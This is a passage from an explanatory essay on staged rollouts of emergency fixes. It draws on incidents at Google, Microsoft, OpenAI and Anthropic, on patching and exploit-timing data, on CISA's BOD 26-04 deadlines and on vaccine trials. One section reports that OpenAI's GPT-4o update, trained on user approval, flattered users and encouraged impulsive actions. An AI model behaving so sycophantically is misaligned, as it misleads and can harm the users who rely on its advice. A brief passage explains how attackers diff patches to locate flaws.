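A third kind of trigger is a condition that the system rarely enters. When Google's engineers turned off the faulty quota check, many copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the database they all needed. The copies had no randomised exponential backoff, in which each program waits a random and increasing time before trying again. This second defect lengthened the recovery in the largest regions. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) suggests that such a defect is hard to test for, because the system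 does not normally run in the mode that reveals it. Engineers can create that mode in a replica by restarting everything at once, though a small replica may not overload its database.

A vendor therefore needs to keep a way to switch off a countermeasure long after the staged release ends. It also needs to treat later data, settings and recovery procedures as changes that can cause harm, even if the countermeasure has run without trouble for months.

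### The Windows update that deleted files

In October 2018 an update to Windows 10 deleted some users' personal files. Windows lets people redirect standard folders, such as Documents, to another drive, and after the previous update some who had done this complained of an extra, empty copy of the folder. Microsoft added code to remove the empty copies. Microsoft's *Updated version of Windows 10 October 2018 Update released to Windows Insiders* (2018) explains that this code, combined with another change, deleted the old folder even when it still held files. People who had redirected a folder without moving its contents lost the files they had left in the old one.

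Microsoft released the update on 2 October, but only to people who clicked "check for updates". Automatic installation was due to start on 9 October, according to PCWorld. Microsoft says it paused the release after two days. Segarra (2018) reported the pause on 6 October in *Microsoft Suspends Windows 10 Update Rollout After Users Report Deleted Files*. According to Microsoft, data loss was reported in 1 in 10,000 installations.

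A harm that rare can easily go undetected in a trial of a few thousand machines. But BetaNews' *Windows Insiders reported the Windows 10 file deletion problem to Microsoft* says that several of Microsoft's volunteer testers, called Windows Insiders, reported this one months before the release. It suggests that the reports may have gone unnoticed among the many others or received too few votes from other testers.

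Unnamed sources in Windows Central's *How a major bug in the Windows 10 October 2018 Update slipped* said instead that engineers had seen the reports but mistaken them for an older, harmless problem. For two years Microsoft had received a few complaints each month from people whose files seemed to have vanished after an update. Windows had signed those people in to a temporary account, and their files were still in the usual one. Microsoft had already added a message explaining this, so engineers thought they had dealt with the problem.

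If this account is right, the trial was large enough to produce real cases, but it lacked a signal to distinguish them from false alarms. BetaNews argues that a longer test would probably have prevented the failure. But more time would also have brought more reports that engineers thought they already understood. A larger group might have helped if somebody had compared the number of reports with the usual number. Suppose Microsoft normally received ten mistaken reports a month, and the fault added ten real ones. Chance alone would produce 20 or more in only about one month in 290, so the increase would have deserved investigation even though each report looked familiar.

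A health gate based on the share of failed installations would not have helped, because a rate of 0.01% would be too small to notice among ordinary failures. When harm is irreversible, one confirmed case may be enough reason to stop a release. Microsoft could not promise to recover the lost files and advised affected users to use their devices as little as possible.

Microsoft's first remedy was to let testers rate how severe a problem was. The rating draws attention to serious complaints, but someone signed in to a temporary account also believes their files are gone and might give the same score as someone whose files were deleted. To tell the two faults apart, engineers would have to ask whether the files reappeared in the usual account, or collect that information automatically.

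Thurrott's *Windows 10 Version 1809 Suffers from Yet Another Data Loss Bug* describes a second fault in the same update, which overwrote existing files without asking when users moved files out of a compressed folder. Testers had reported this fault months earlier too, but their warnings again went unheeded.

Microsoft re-released the update on 13 November, according to its *Windows 10 Quality approach for a complex ecosystem* (2018). Its executive Fortin conceded that even a multi-part detection process will miss some problems in a system as varied as Windows, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Windows 10 Update Process* (2018). MSPoweruser's *Microsoft explains why the October 2018 issue should never have happened* criticised him for not properly explaining the failure. For the next large update, in May 2019, Microsoft lengthened the final preview phase, invested in machine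 learning to detect serious problems and let all users pause updates for up to 35 days. The longer preview gives rare faults more time to appear, but engineers still have to recognise them.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the update had passed.

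The offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions before release, generally looked good. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new model while others kept the old one, and the results suggested that people liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it launched the update based on the favourable results.

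The trial lacked the right signal because it measured users' approval, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, direct comparisons and patterns of use. The update had added the same kind of ratings to the model's training, as a reward for answers users liked. The trial was therefore partly testing whether the model had become better at winning approval, which a flattering model does well.

A larger trial would have made the case for the mistaken launch look stronger and the testers' doubts easier to dismiss. Suppose 55% of users prefer the flattering model. A trial with 1,000 comparisons would put the figure between about 52% and 58%, and one with 100,000 would put it between 54.7% and 55.3%. Both ranges are above 50%, so both trials would favour a launch.

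A longer trial might have helped a little. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company as admitting that it had focused on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. After several weeks, someone who asks for advice every day may tire of constant praise or suffer from acting on it. But engineers would still have needed to measure something other than approval. They could have learned more quickly by having reviewers read a few hundred answers and check them for flattery.

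Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and the A/B test over its expert testers. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* argues that OpenAI released the update prematurely, given its public promises of rigorous measurement. Both criticisms are easier to make in hindsight. OpenAI does not say how often its testers have had vague doubts about updates that turned out to be harmless, so outsiders can't tell how many good releases it would delay if it always acted on such doubts. In this case waiting would have done little harm, because no attack was under way.

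OpenAI has since made behaviour and personality problems grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the release process and planned an optional early phase for users who want to give direct feedback. The published remedies do not include a slower rollout. The volunteers in the early phase may not resemble ordinary users, but they can describe a problem that nobody thought to measure.

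### Faults that Anthropic could not isolate

Between August and early September 2025, three faults lowered the quality of answers from Anthropic's Claude models. Before a full release, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and spot checks and releases changes to small canary groups. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) explains why these checks did not isolate the faults.

The first fault, on 5 August, sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour. The second fault, introduced on 25 August, sometimes inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or put obvious errors into code. In the third, a fault in the compiler, which translates code for the chips, made some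 models choose the wrong words.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic at first could not tell the complaints apart from normal variation. Its evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Each fault also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports did not indicate a single cause.

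The routing error shows why collecting more data alone would have been inefficient. Suppose Claude completes 50% of tasks when requests go to the right servers, but only 40% when they go to the wrong ones. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall success rate falls by 0.08 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, engineers would need about 6 million tasks in the canary group and as many in the control group. If they recorded which server handled each task and compared correctly routed tasks with misrouted ones, about 400 of each would be enough.

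More time was not enough to catch the routing error either. It had been running for 24 days when the traffic change made it worse. The harm was uneven because once a message went to the wrong server, later messages in the same conversation usually went there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code had at least one misrouted message during the period, and some had many. An average over all requests would not show how much these users were affected.

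The compiler fault was dormant for at least eight months. In December 2024, engineers noticed that their software sometimes dropped the most likely next word, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they corrected what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which had also been masking a deeper fault. That fault appeared only with certain models and amounts of simultaneous work, and its behavior could change when engineers turned on debugging tools. An emergency countermeasure could mask a deeper fault in the same way, so when a vendor replaces a temporary filter with a permanent patch, removing the filter is a further change that needs its own trial.

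Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones and added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. It also said it would run quality checks continuously on the systems that serve customers and build better tools for investigating users' reports.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three more changes that made Claude Code worse in March and April 2026. In one, the tool was supposed to discard old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. Instead it kept discarding reasoning for the rest of the session, which made Claude seem forgetful. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch the fault. An unrelated display change hid it in most of the sessions where staff might have noticed it, and engineers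 took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

Another change told Claude to keep its answers short. It passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of evaluations after the release showed a 3% drop on one of them. The missing element was again the signal, because the extra weeks repeated tests that couldn't detect the problem. Anthropic now plans soak periods, broader evaluations and gradual rollouts for any change that might reduce the model's intelligence, and it wants more of its staff to use the same version as the public. The slow recognition also damaged users' trust. Fortune (2026) reported that some heavy users had cancelled their subscriptions and that several felt the company had dismissed their complaints.

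### Whether the stages still limited the damage

Staged release reduced the harm from the Windows update even though the trial missed the fault. It did not do so for the other changes, as shown by how widely each had been released when its fault was discovered.

| Change | Coverage when the developer recognised the harm | Time from release to halt, switch-off or rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Google's quota check | Every region | 14 days, with crashes only in the last 40 minutes |
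| Windows update | Only people who had asked for it | Two days |
| GPT-4o update | Everyone due to receive it | Four days, plus one to complete the rollback |
| Claude routing error | All Sonnet 4 traffic, with up to 16% of requests misrouted | 30 days |

Windows 10 had more than 700 million active devices, according to The Windows Club. At the reported rate, a full release would have deleted files on about 70,000 of them. The benefit of staging was smaller than that, because Microsoft would also have stopped an unstaged release once people complained. If 5% of devices had installed the update by then, about 3,500 would have lost files. People who seek out an update early may also redirect their folders more or less often than others, so the rate could have been different in a full release. Still, limiting the first week to volunteers almost certainly saved many people's files.

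The security vendor's emergency schedule would not have provided this benefit, because it reaches the whole fleet after 12 hours and Microsoft needed two days to recognise the harm and halt the release. About ten of the first 100,000 machines would have lost files before the final stage, but the vendor would have had only hours to hear from their owners, believe them and act.

Releasing Google's code region by region did not limit the outage, but keeping the new policy data in one region for a few minutes would probably have confined it to that region. The share of Claude requests misrouted in early August was small because of how Anthropic happened to distribute its traffic, not because of a cautious release. Separate platforms did provide some protection, since the other two faults never reached customers who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services.

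OpenAI might have limited the damage with a slower rollout. It began the rollout on Thursday 24 April, finished it on Friday, and recognised the problem by Sunday. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If OpenAI had paused at 10% of users over the weekend, tens of millions of people could still have used the new model and complained about it, while the rest kept the old one. Pausing might have worked where a larger A/B test would not, because the warning after the launch included users' comments about the model as well as their ratings.

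Once the harm was clear, OpenAI reduced much of the sycophancy on Sunday night by changing the model's standing instructions, before it began a full rollback on Monday.

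## Measurements of attack speed, patching delay and faulty patches

The 0.1% hourly attack rate and 2% chance of a disastrous fault in the security vendor example are invented. Researchers have measured some of the quantities behind such figures, including how soon attackers exploit a new flaw, how long organisations take to patch it and how often patches go wrong. The hourly attack rate is much harder to measure, because that requires knowing how many vulnerable machines exist and when attackers broke into each one.

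### How soon attacks begin

On 3 December 2025 the developers of React disclosed the flaw CVE-2025-55182 (its number in the public catalogue of known software flaws) and released patches for it. The flaw let outsiders run their own code on a web server without logging in. Amazon saw hacking groups linked to China trying to exploit it within hours, and Cloudflare was still adjusting its filters against it two days later. These observations show when attempted attacks began, but the protection-lost formula also requires the share of vulnerable machines that attackers compromised.

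A broader figure comes from Action1's *CISA BOD 26-04*, which reports that attackers used 28.3% of flaws with publicly available exploits (working attack code) within 24 hours of disclosure. The figure excludes the many flaws with no published exploit. Action1 sells patching software, so it benefits if customers believe they must patch within a day.

Older data suggest that many attacks start before anyone announces the flaw. *Software Updates Strategies* (Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci, 2022) studied 118 flaws exploited between 2008 and 2020 by advanced persistent threats, which are skilled groups, often working for governments, that pursue chosen targets over long periods. These groups first exploited about 40% of the flaws before the CVE entry appeared in the US national database, and another 27% within the following month. They first exploited about one flaw in ten more than a year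 after publication.

The delay in a staged release leads to compromised machines only while attacks are under way. Suppose a vendor begins its 12-hour release as soon as it discloses a flaw. If attackers immediately start compromising 0.1% of uncovered machines per hour, they will compromise about 11,000 of the vendor's million machines. If they start the next day, they will compromise none because the release will be complete. If attacks began within 12 hours for 28.3% of flaws, the average loss would be at most about 3,200 machines per flaw.

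That average may help a vendor set its normal schedule, but in an emergency the vendor usually has more information. If customers are already reporting break-ins, the attack rate is above zero from the first hour, so the average no longer applies.

### What attackers learn from a patch

An attacker can locate a flaw by comparing the old and new versions of a program. A tool matches their functions, the small units from which programs are built. Most are unchanged, but one that has changed may contain a new check, for example that a piece of text is no longer than 256 characters. The attacker then sends longer text to an unpatched copy, sees what breaks and develops the failure into a working attack. With open-source software such as React, the attacker can read the change directly.

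Some vendors combine security fixes with other changes or barely describe the fixes. Massacci and Di Tizio (2023), in *Are Software Updates Useless Against Advanced Persistent Threats?*, cite a WhatsApp update that fixed a critical flaw exploited by the spyware company NSO Group. Its release note described only a change that let users see stickers in full size. Massacci and Di Tizio doubt that vendors combine changes in order to hide flaws. A vague description might slow attackers a little, but it also keeps customers from learning that the update is urgent.

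A canary release can therefore let attackers start work on an exploit while most machines are still unpatched. If attackers control one in 10,000 of the machines the vendor updates, a random canary group of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including at least one of them, and a group of 10,000 has a 63% chance. A larger group is more likely to reveal a rare fault, but it is also more likely to give the patch to an attacker.

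The vendor can reduce the risk of attackers obtaining a copy of the countermeasure by using its own staff's computers for the first stage. It can also keep the countermeasure on its own servers, where attackers can probe its behaviour but can't take it apart. Neither option works for every patch. If attackers obtain a copy, the faster they can turn it into an attack, the more protection the later stages lose.

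AI seems to be shortening that time, but the evidence is limited. In the Drupal case described earlier, the time was 51 minutes instead of an estimated two days or more. DePinto and Wang claim in *How CISA's BOD 26-04 changes vulnerability prioritization* that attackers can now weaponise flaws in hours or minutes, which once took skilled hackers weeks or months. They give no measurements, and they work for Datadog, which sells tools for ranking flaws. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) says only that attackers' use of AI "may further narrow" the time between a patch's release and the exploitation of the flaw it fixes.

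If the Drupal times are typical, AI makes a much larger difference to a vendor that releases patches within hours than to a company that takes weeks to patch. With a two-day head start, the vendor would finish its 12-hour schedule before the attack was ready. With a 51-minute head start, its machines would be exposed to a working attack for a total of about 10.3 million machine-hours. A company that takes 43 days to patch would be exposed for about 41 days in the first case and 43 in the second, an increase of about 5%.

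### How long organisations take to patch

In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that CISA lists as known to be exploited, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to full resolution rose to 43 days. These figures come from Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, as summarised by two CISA officials, Butera and Spring, quoted in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

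The median presumably covers only flaws that organisations finished fixing, since no median can be calculated for all flaws when three quarters remain at least partly open. "Fully" fixed also excludes cases where an organisation patches 990 of 1,000 machines within a day, removing most of the risk, but never finds the other ten. The figures therefore don't show what share of machines was unprotected each day, which the protection-lost formula needs.

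Even so, 43 days is 86 times as long as the vendor's 12-hour schedule. If a customer installs the patch 43 days after the vendor finishes its stages, dropping the stages would shorten the total wait by about 1%. At a constant attack rate of 0.1% per hour, a machine has a 1.2% chance of being compromised during a 12-hour wait and a 64% chance over 43 days.

Other surveys found long delays. Di Tizio and colleagues cite figures from the training organisation SANS in which 25% of enterprises updated weekly, 58% monthly and 8% quarterly. They also cite a study of 28,000 enterprises, in which enterprises took more than 200 days to update 90% of their machines to the latest version with no known vulnerabilities.

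Testing accounts for part of this delay. Companies run regression tests, which check that existing functions still work after a change, because updates can break their in-house software. The figures don't separate testing time from time spent finding affected machines, getting approval or waiting for a maintenance window. A company that shortens its soak time from a week to a day may gain little if the patch then waits a month for the next window.

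Release stages that last hours matter most when the vendor installs the countermeasure itself, as CrowdStrike and Cloudflare do. The countermeasure does not wait a month in the customer's patch queue, so the stages can account for nearly all of the delay.

### State-linked attack campaigns and prompt updating

Di Tizio and colleagues also estimated how much protection companies lose by updating late. They used more than 500 public reports to compile data on 352 attack campaigns by 86 groups. Only 162 used a software flaw, and 119 of those relied entirely on flaws already in the public database when the attackers used them. Many of the campaigns that used no software flaw used deceptive emails, which a patch would not have stopped.

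For the comparison, the researchers chose five widely used programs: Microsoft Office 2016, Acrobat Reader, Flash Player, Adobe Air and Oracle's Java software. About 70 campaigns attacked these programs, or 44% of the campaigns that exploited flaws. The researchers then asked which campaigns would have succeeded against a company that followed a given update schedule between January 2008 and January 2020.

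The attack reports usually gave only the month a campaign started. If a campaign and an update fell in the same month, the researchers could not tell which came first, so they calculated the result both ways.

| Update policy | Updates installed | Chance of compromise if updates came first | If attacks came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every version immediately | 360 | 22% | 58% |
| Every version, one month late | 357 | 58% | 64% |
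| Only after a flaw is published, one month late | 44 | 61% | 67% |
| Every version, three months late | 350 | 72% | 75% |
| Only after a flaw is published, three months late | 44 | 74% | 76% |
| Every version, seven months late | 337 | 86% | 88% |
| Only after a flaw is published, seven months late | 44 | 85% | 86% |

If updates came first, delaying them by a month raised the risk of compromise from 22% to 58%, or about 2.6 times, compared with updating immediately. Both percentages are for a company that a campaign has targeted, so they are much higher than the risk for an average company. The odds of compromise, which are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, rose 4.9 times.

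If attacks came first, the advantage of immediate updating nearly disappears, with a 58% risk compared with 64% for a one-month delay. The truth probably lies between these extremes. The data therefore support patching within weeks rather than months, but are little help in judging a delay of hours. As a rough estimate, if the campaigns and updates that shared a month fell on random days of it, a 12-hour delay would raise the risk by about 0.6 percentage points. The real increase could be larger, because attackers who study a new patch are likely to strike soon after its release.

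Companies that waited for a published flaw before updating installed only 12% as many updates as those that installed every version with the same delay, but did about as well. With a one-month delay, the two policies led to the same outcome in at least 90% of campaigns, allowing for sampling error. Massacci and Di Tizio conclude that a company that can't update immediately might as well wait for a published flaw. They argue that the other updates take up administrators' time, may break software and do almost nothing for security. They also say that software updates are not the way to get more security.

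That last claim is too strong, because in the same data the risk rises steeply as delays grow from one month to seven. The evidence also comes from five desktop programs and includes no campaigns after January 2020. Attacks on such programs often relied on someone opening an email, whereas an exposed web server can be attacked without any user action. With about 70 campaigns, the study could easily miss a difference of several percentage points between the two policies.

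The two policies hardly conflict for an emergency patch. Vendors usually publish the flaw together with the patch, so a company that waits for publication would install the patch too. Waiting for publication helps a company avoid routine updates, which could leave its staff more time to test and install urgent ones. The study did not model a company that ignored routine updates but installed urgent ones within three days.

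### How often patches are faulty

Fault rates are hard to compare because researchers count different things. The 18% rate in Beattie and colleagues' study is the share of patches that vendors later revised or withdrew. A revised patch might have crashed machines or only failed to close the flaw. The rate also excludes any fault that a vendor quietly corrected in a later version. The sample had only 112 patches, so the underlying rate could be anywhere from 12% to 26%.

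Massacci and Di Tizio cite a much higher figure from a 2019 study of Android apps by Huang and colleagues. Updating a vulnerable library, a package of code written by somebody else, has up to a 50% chance of crashing the app that uses it. This is a maximum rather than an average, and it concerns code that one developer updates inside another developer's app, which is more likely to break than a program whose maker has tested the whole product.

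Microsoft's figure of one in 10,000 for the deleted files in October 2018 was a rate per installation of a single faulty update. A vendor needs the fault rate per patch to estimate how often patches will cause trouble, and the rate per installation to decide how large a canary group must be to reveal a fault. Very few studies provide both rates for the same set of patches.

Rates of patches that fail to fix the flaw are measured even less often, because these patches cause no errors. A perfect record of outages would therefore still underestimate the share of faulty patches.

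The 18% figure still allows a rough test of the vendor's schedule. If discovery followed a steady half-life of 17.5 days, the median in the same study, users would find about 2% of the faults in the first 12 hours. The 12-hour schedule would then catch a fault in about 0.35% of all patches. Even if every such fault would have disabled the whole fleet, the stages would prevent more harm than they caused only at attack rates below about 0.03% per hour.

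This estimate is probably too pessimistic about a modern canary group. Around 2000, finding a fault often depended on an administrator noticing and reporting it, whereas an automatic health gate can detect a crash within minutes. But the estimate is too generous in treating every fault as a disaster for the whole fleet. A vendor could get a better figure from its own releases by recording how often each stage has stopped a serious fault that earlier stages missed.

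### Which flaws federal agencies must fix in three days

CISA's June 2026 directive, BOD 26-04, sets deadlines for US civilian agencies by applying the four criteria mentioned earlier as yes-or-no questions:

- Is the flaw on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can outsiders reach the machine over a public network such as the internet?
- Can attackers reliably automate every step, from finding a target to exploiting it?
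- Does the attack give total control of the software or reveal all the information on the system?

The three-day deadline applies when the answer to at least three of these questions is yes. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all 16 combinations of answers in the directive. CERT/CC is a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws.

| Deadline | Combinations |
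|---|---|
| 3 days, plus a check for intruders | Listed as exploited and gives total control, and the machine is exposed, the attack can be automated, or both |
| 3 days | Exposed and automatable, and either listed as exploited or gives total control |
| 14 days | Any other listed flaw; an unlisted flaw on an exposed machine that is either automatable or gives total control |
| 60 days | An unlisted flaw that meets only the exposure test; an unlisted, automatable flaw on a machine that is not exposed |
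| Next major upgrade | An unlisted flaw that is not automatable, on a machine that is not exposed |

Some published summaries differ from this table. Wiley Rein's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), a law firm's alert, describes the three-day deadline only for flaws that meet all four criteria. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) says that any listed flaw giving total control has a three-day deadline, but the directive's table sets a 14-day deadline if the machine is not exposed and the attack cannot be automated. AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies* quotes Butera as saying that "three or more" attributes require patching in three days, which agrees with the table.

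At one large civilian agency that CISA analysed but has not named, 1% of vulnerabilities fell under the three-day deadline, and staff could leave more than 60% until the next upgrade. Other agencies may have a larger share of exposed machines. Still, not having to hurry with the 60% gives staff more time to prepare replicas and canary groups for the urgent 1%.

Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on 'highest risk' vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that federal patching deadlines previously averaged two to three weeks. Butera told reporters that CISA chose three days rather than 24 hours because it thought agencies could meet the longer deadline. The limit therefore reflects what agencies can manage as well as how fast attackers move. Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet even the three-day deadline.

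Very short deadlines were already in use before the directive. On the day CISA issued the directive, Beardsley and a colleague at runZero, a security company, counted 31 listed flaws with three-day deadlines and expected the number to rise sharply. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the new timetable in full. On a Tuesday in October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* that agencies had until that Thursday to deal with flaws in PHP, a language used to build websites. The flaws could let attackers take over web servers without a password, but it was unclear how many attacks had succeeded.

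Agencies may also lose time working out which deadline applies. CISA says they need only determine whether a machine is exposed, because it publishes the answers to the other three questions for every catalogued flaw. But VulnCheck, which sells its own ratings, says only 45.8% of catalogued flaws have those answers. For the rest, an agency would have to judge whether attackers can automate the attack and how much control they would gain.

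Exposure can also be hard to judge. runZero asks whether a machine behind a firewall becomes exposed when someone discovers a flaw that could make the firewall let traffic through. An agency that is too confident the machine is not exposed may give itself 14 days to patch it when it should have taken three.

### What fits into three days

CISA's guidance for agencies sets aside no time for testing patches, judging by the timetable in Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. Within two hours of CISA adding a flaw to its list, agencies should work out whether the flaw needs urgent treatment. They should collect evidence and then apply critical patches between hours 2 and 24, analyse the evidence between hours 24 and 48, and produce a report by hour 72.

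An agency has to collect the evidence before it patches because many patches require a restart, which erases the data in a machine's memory. Patching also does not remove an attacker who is already inside. So even an agency that skips every trial can't always patch at once, and it may have to treat some newly patched machines as compromised.

A short staged release still fits. The following schedule is one possibility for an agency that already has a patch and a replica ready.

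| Hours since listing | Step | Coverage at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Find the affected machines | 0% |
| 2 to 6 | Save evidence and test the patch in a sandbox replica | 0% |
| 6 to 10 | Patch a canary group and watch it | 1% |
| 10 to 18 | Patch a larger group and watch it | 10% |
| 18 to 24 | Patch the remaining machines | 100% |
| 24 to 72 | Look for intruders, repair failed installations and report | 100% |

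This plan meets the 24-hour target for patching and leaves two days before the legal deadline. If a serious fault appears in the larger group at hour 18 and the vendor takes 24 hours to correct it, the agency can test the new patch in the replica, repeat both stages and finish at hour 64. A second fault that took another day to correct would make the agency miss the deadline. Neither NIST's routine schedule nor the ten-day wait that Beattie and colleagues suggested would fit within the deadline.

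The two stages would delay patching of the 2,000 affected machines by an average of about 11 hours, compared with patching them all in the six hours after the replica test. At an attack rate of 0.1% per hour, about 22 more machines would be compromised. The stages would be worthwhile if they had more than about a 1.1% chance of catching a fault that would otherwise disable the whole fleet.

A canary group of 20 machines would provide little evidence about rare faults, because a clean result would be compatible with a fault that affects up to 14% of machines. After the larger stage of 200 machines, the limit would be about 1.5%. An agency should choose canary machines that cover its most important configurations, and rely on the vendor's larger trial for evidence about rare faults, as long as the vendor's machines resemble its own.

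An agency that needs more time should contact CISA if a special case makes a particular patch severely difficult to install, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*. This exception is for unusual systems and does not give every agency extra days for testing.

An agency can gain time more dependably by changing the conditions that set the deadline. If it disconnects a machine from the internet, the machine no longer counts as exposed and the deadline may move. The deadline moves from three days to 14 for a listed flaw that is automatable but gives only partial control, and also to 14 days for a listed flaw that gives total control but can't be automated. If the flaw is unlisted but is automatable and gives total control, the agency gets 60 days. If the flaw is listed, automatable and gives total control, the deadline stays at three days even after the machine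 is disconnected.

FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud companies serving the government, gives them a similar option. A provider no longer has to fully fix a flaw on the urgent timetable once it has ensured that attackers can no longer reach the flaw from the internet or automate the attack. A filter rule could do this within hours and leave more time to test the permanent patch. The provider would still need to try the rule on a small group first, because the rule is itself an emergency countermeasure.

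## Trials and safety surveillance of emergency vaccines

Doctors were releasing countermeasures in stages long before software companies did. A new vaccine goes to a few volunteers, then to thousands of people in trials, and then to millions while health agencies watch for harm. The Oxford Vaccine Group describes a trial that began with five volunteers. Staff vaccinated them in small groups, waited 48 hours before vaccinating the last two, and monitored all five for a week. An independent committee then reviewed the results before more volunteers could join. Software engineers would call the five volunteers a canary group, the waiting period a soak time, and the committee's review a health gate. Seeing no serious reactions in five people is compatible with a reaction rate of up to 45%, so a stage this small can catch only very common reactions.

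### The ring trial in Guinea

In 2015, towards the end of the West African Ebola epidemic, researchers in Guinea tested rVSV-ZEBOV, a vaccine later sold as Ervebo. Trials ordinarily give some participants a placebo, but the published protocol, *The ring vaccination trial* (2015), explains that people in Guinea and abroad objected to leaving vulnerable people unprotected when a possibly effective vaccine was available. The researchers therefore compared immediate vaccination with vaccination 21 days later. About 95% of Ebola cases appear within 21 days of infection, so the delay was long enough to show a difference.

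The trial formed a ring around each confirmed case, made up of the patient's contacts and the contacts of those contacts, typically about 80 people. Staff closed the list of members before a random draw decided when the ring would receive the vaccine, so the draw could not influence who was on it. Rings allowed the trial to recruit people where the virus was spreading, which mattered because the epidemic was shrinking and few people elsewhere would have caught Ebola.

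The researchers counted only cases that began at least ten days after randomization, because anyone who fell ill sooner had probably caught the virus before the vaccine could work. The table shows the final results from *Efficacy and effectiveness of an rVSV-vectored vaccine in preventing Ebola virus disease* (Henao-Restrepo, Camacho and colleagues, 2017).

| | Immediate vaccination | Vaccination after 21 days |
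|---|---|---|
| Rings | 51 | 47 |
| Eligible people | 3,232 | 3,096 |
| People vaccinated on schedule | 2,119 | 2,041 |
| Cases among eligible people, days 0 to 9 | 20 | 21 |
| Cases from day 10, main comparison | 0 among those vaccinated | 16 among all eligible people |

The two groups had almost the same number of cases in the first ten days, which suggests they faced a similar risk. After that, no one vaccinated in the immediate group fell ill. The estimated efficacy was 100%, with a 95% interval from 68.9% to 100%.

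The sixteen cases came from seven rings, and because people in a ring infect one another, they are weaker evidence than sixteen independent cases would be. If the vaccine had done nothing, the chance of all seven rings being in the delayed group would have been about 0.45%. The main comparison was also slightly unfair because it compared people who had agreed to vaccination with everyone eligible in the delayed rings, including those who would have refused. When the researchers counted only people in the delayed rings who had consented on the first day, ten cases remained and the lower limit for efficacy fell to 63.5%.

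### What the three-week delay cost

The protocol called for about 190 rings, with a first analysis after about 100. To stop early for success, the p-value at that analysis had to be below 0.0027, a strict limit like those sequential tests use to avoid false alarms. The result missed this limit. But after considering the interim efficacy of 100% and the small number of Ebola cases still occurring, the independent safety board recommended ending the delayed group. On 31 July 2015 the researchers began offering every new ring immediate vaccination. With so few new rings to recruit, a longer comparison would have made more contacts wait three weeks and added little evidence.

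The final figures suggest that delaying vaccination led to roughly nine extra cases among eligible people. In the rings vaccinated immediately, seven eligible people who never received the vaccine fell ill from day 10 onwards. At that rate, the delayed rings would have had about seven cases among eligible people instead of 16. Because so few rings were affected, the true number of extra cases could be much higher or close to zero. The effect on whole rings, including people who were too young or otherwise ineligible, is just as uncertain. *Ring vaccination with rVSV-ZEBOV under expanded access in response to an outbreak* quotes an interim estimate of 75%, with an interval from −7% to 94%.

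More people went without protection because the trial took time to set up. Guinea had 476 Ebola cases during the trial, and the researchers formed no ring around 281 of them, mostly in March and April while teams were still in training. *Development of Pandemic Vaccines* reports that two other vaccine trials in the region, PREVAIL and STRIVE, began too late in the epidemic to measure efficacy.

The trial provided less evidence about safety. Staff vaccinated 5,837 people, including those outside the random comparison, and visited them six times over 84 days. More than half reported a symptom in the first two weeks, usually a mild one such as a headache. Of the 80 serious events, 39 were cases of Ebola and four were injuries from road accidents. The study's doctors attributed two events, a fever and a severe allergic reaction, to the vaccine and thought a third was possibly related. All three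 people recovered. A harm that affected none of the 5,837 could still affect about 510 people in a million, and the visits could not detect harms that began after day 84.

### Three harms that emerged during mass vaccination

The table compares four vaccines that millions of people received before anyone had established a serious harm. The last two columns apply the rule of three and the related formula for a trial's power. Both calculations assume that researchers follow each recipient long enough for the harm to appear. A trial that vaccinates 20,000 people is large for an emergency. About that many people received Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine in its main trial.

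| Vaccine and harm | Extra cases per million | Chance of at least one among 20,000 recipients | Recipients needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| US swine influenza vaccine, 1976: Guillain-Barré syndrome | About 10 | 18% | 300,000 |
| Pandemrix, 2009: narcolepsy in children and adolescents | About 54 | 66% | 55,000 |
| AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine, first dose: clotting | 14.9 | 26% | 200,000 |
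| Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine: clotting | 3.5 | 7% | 850,000 |

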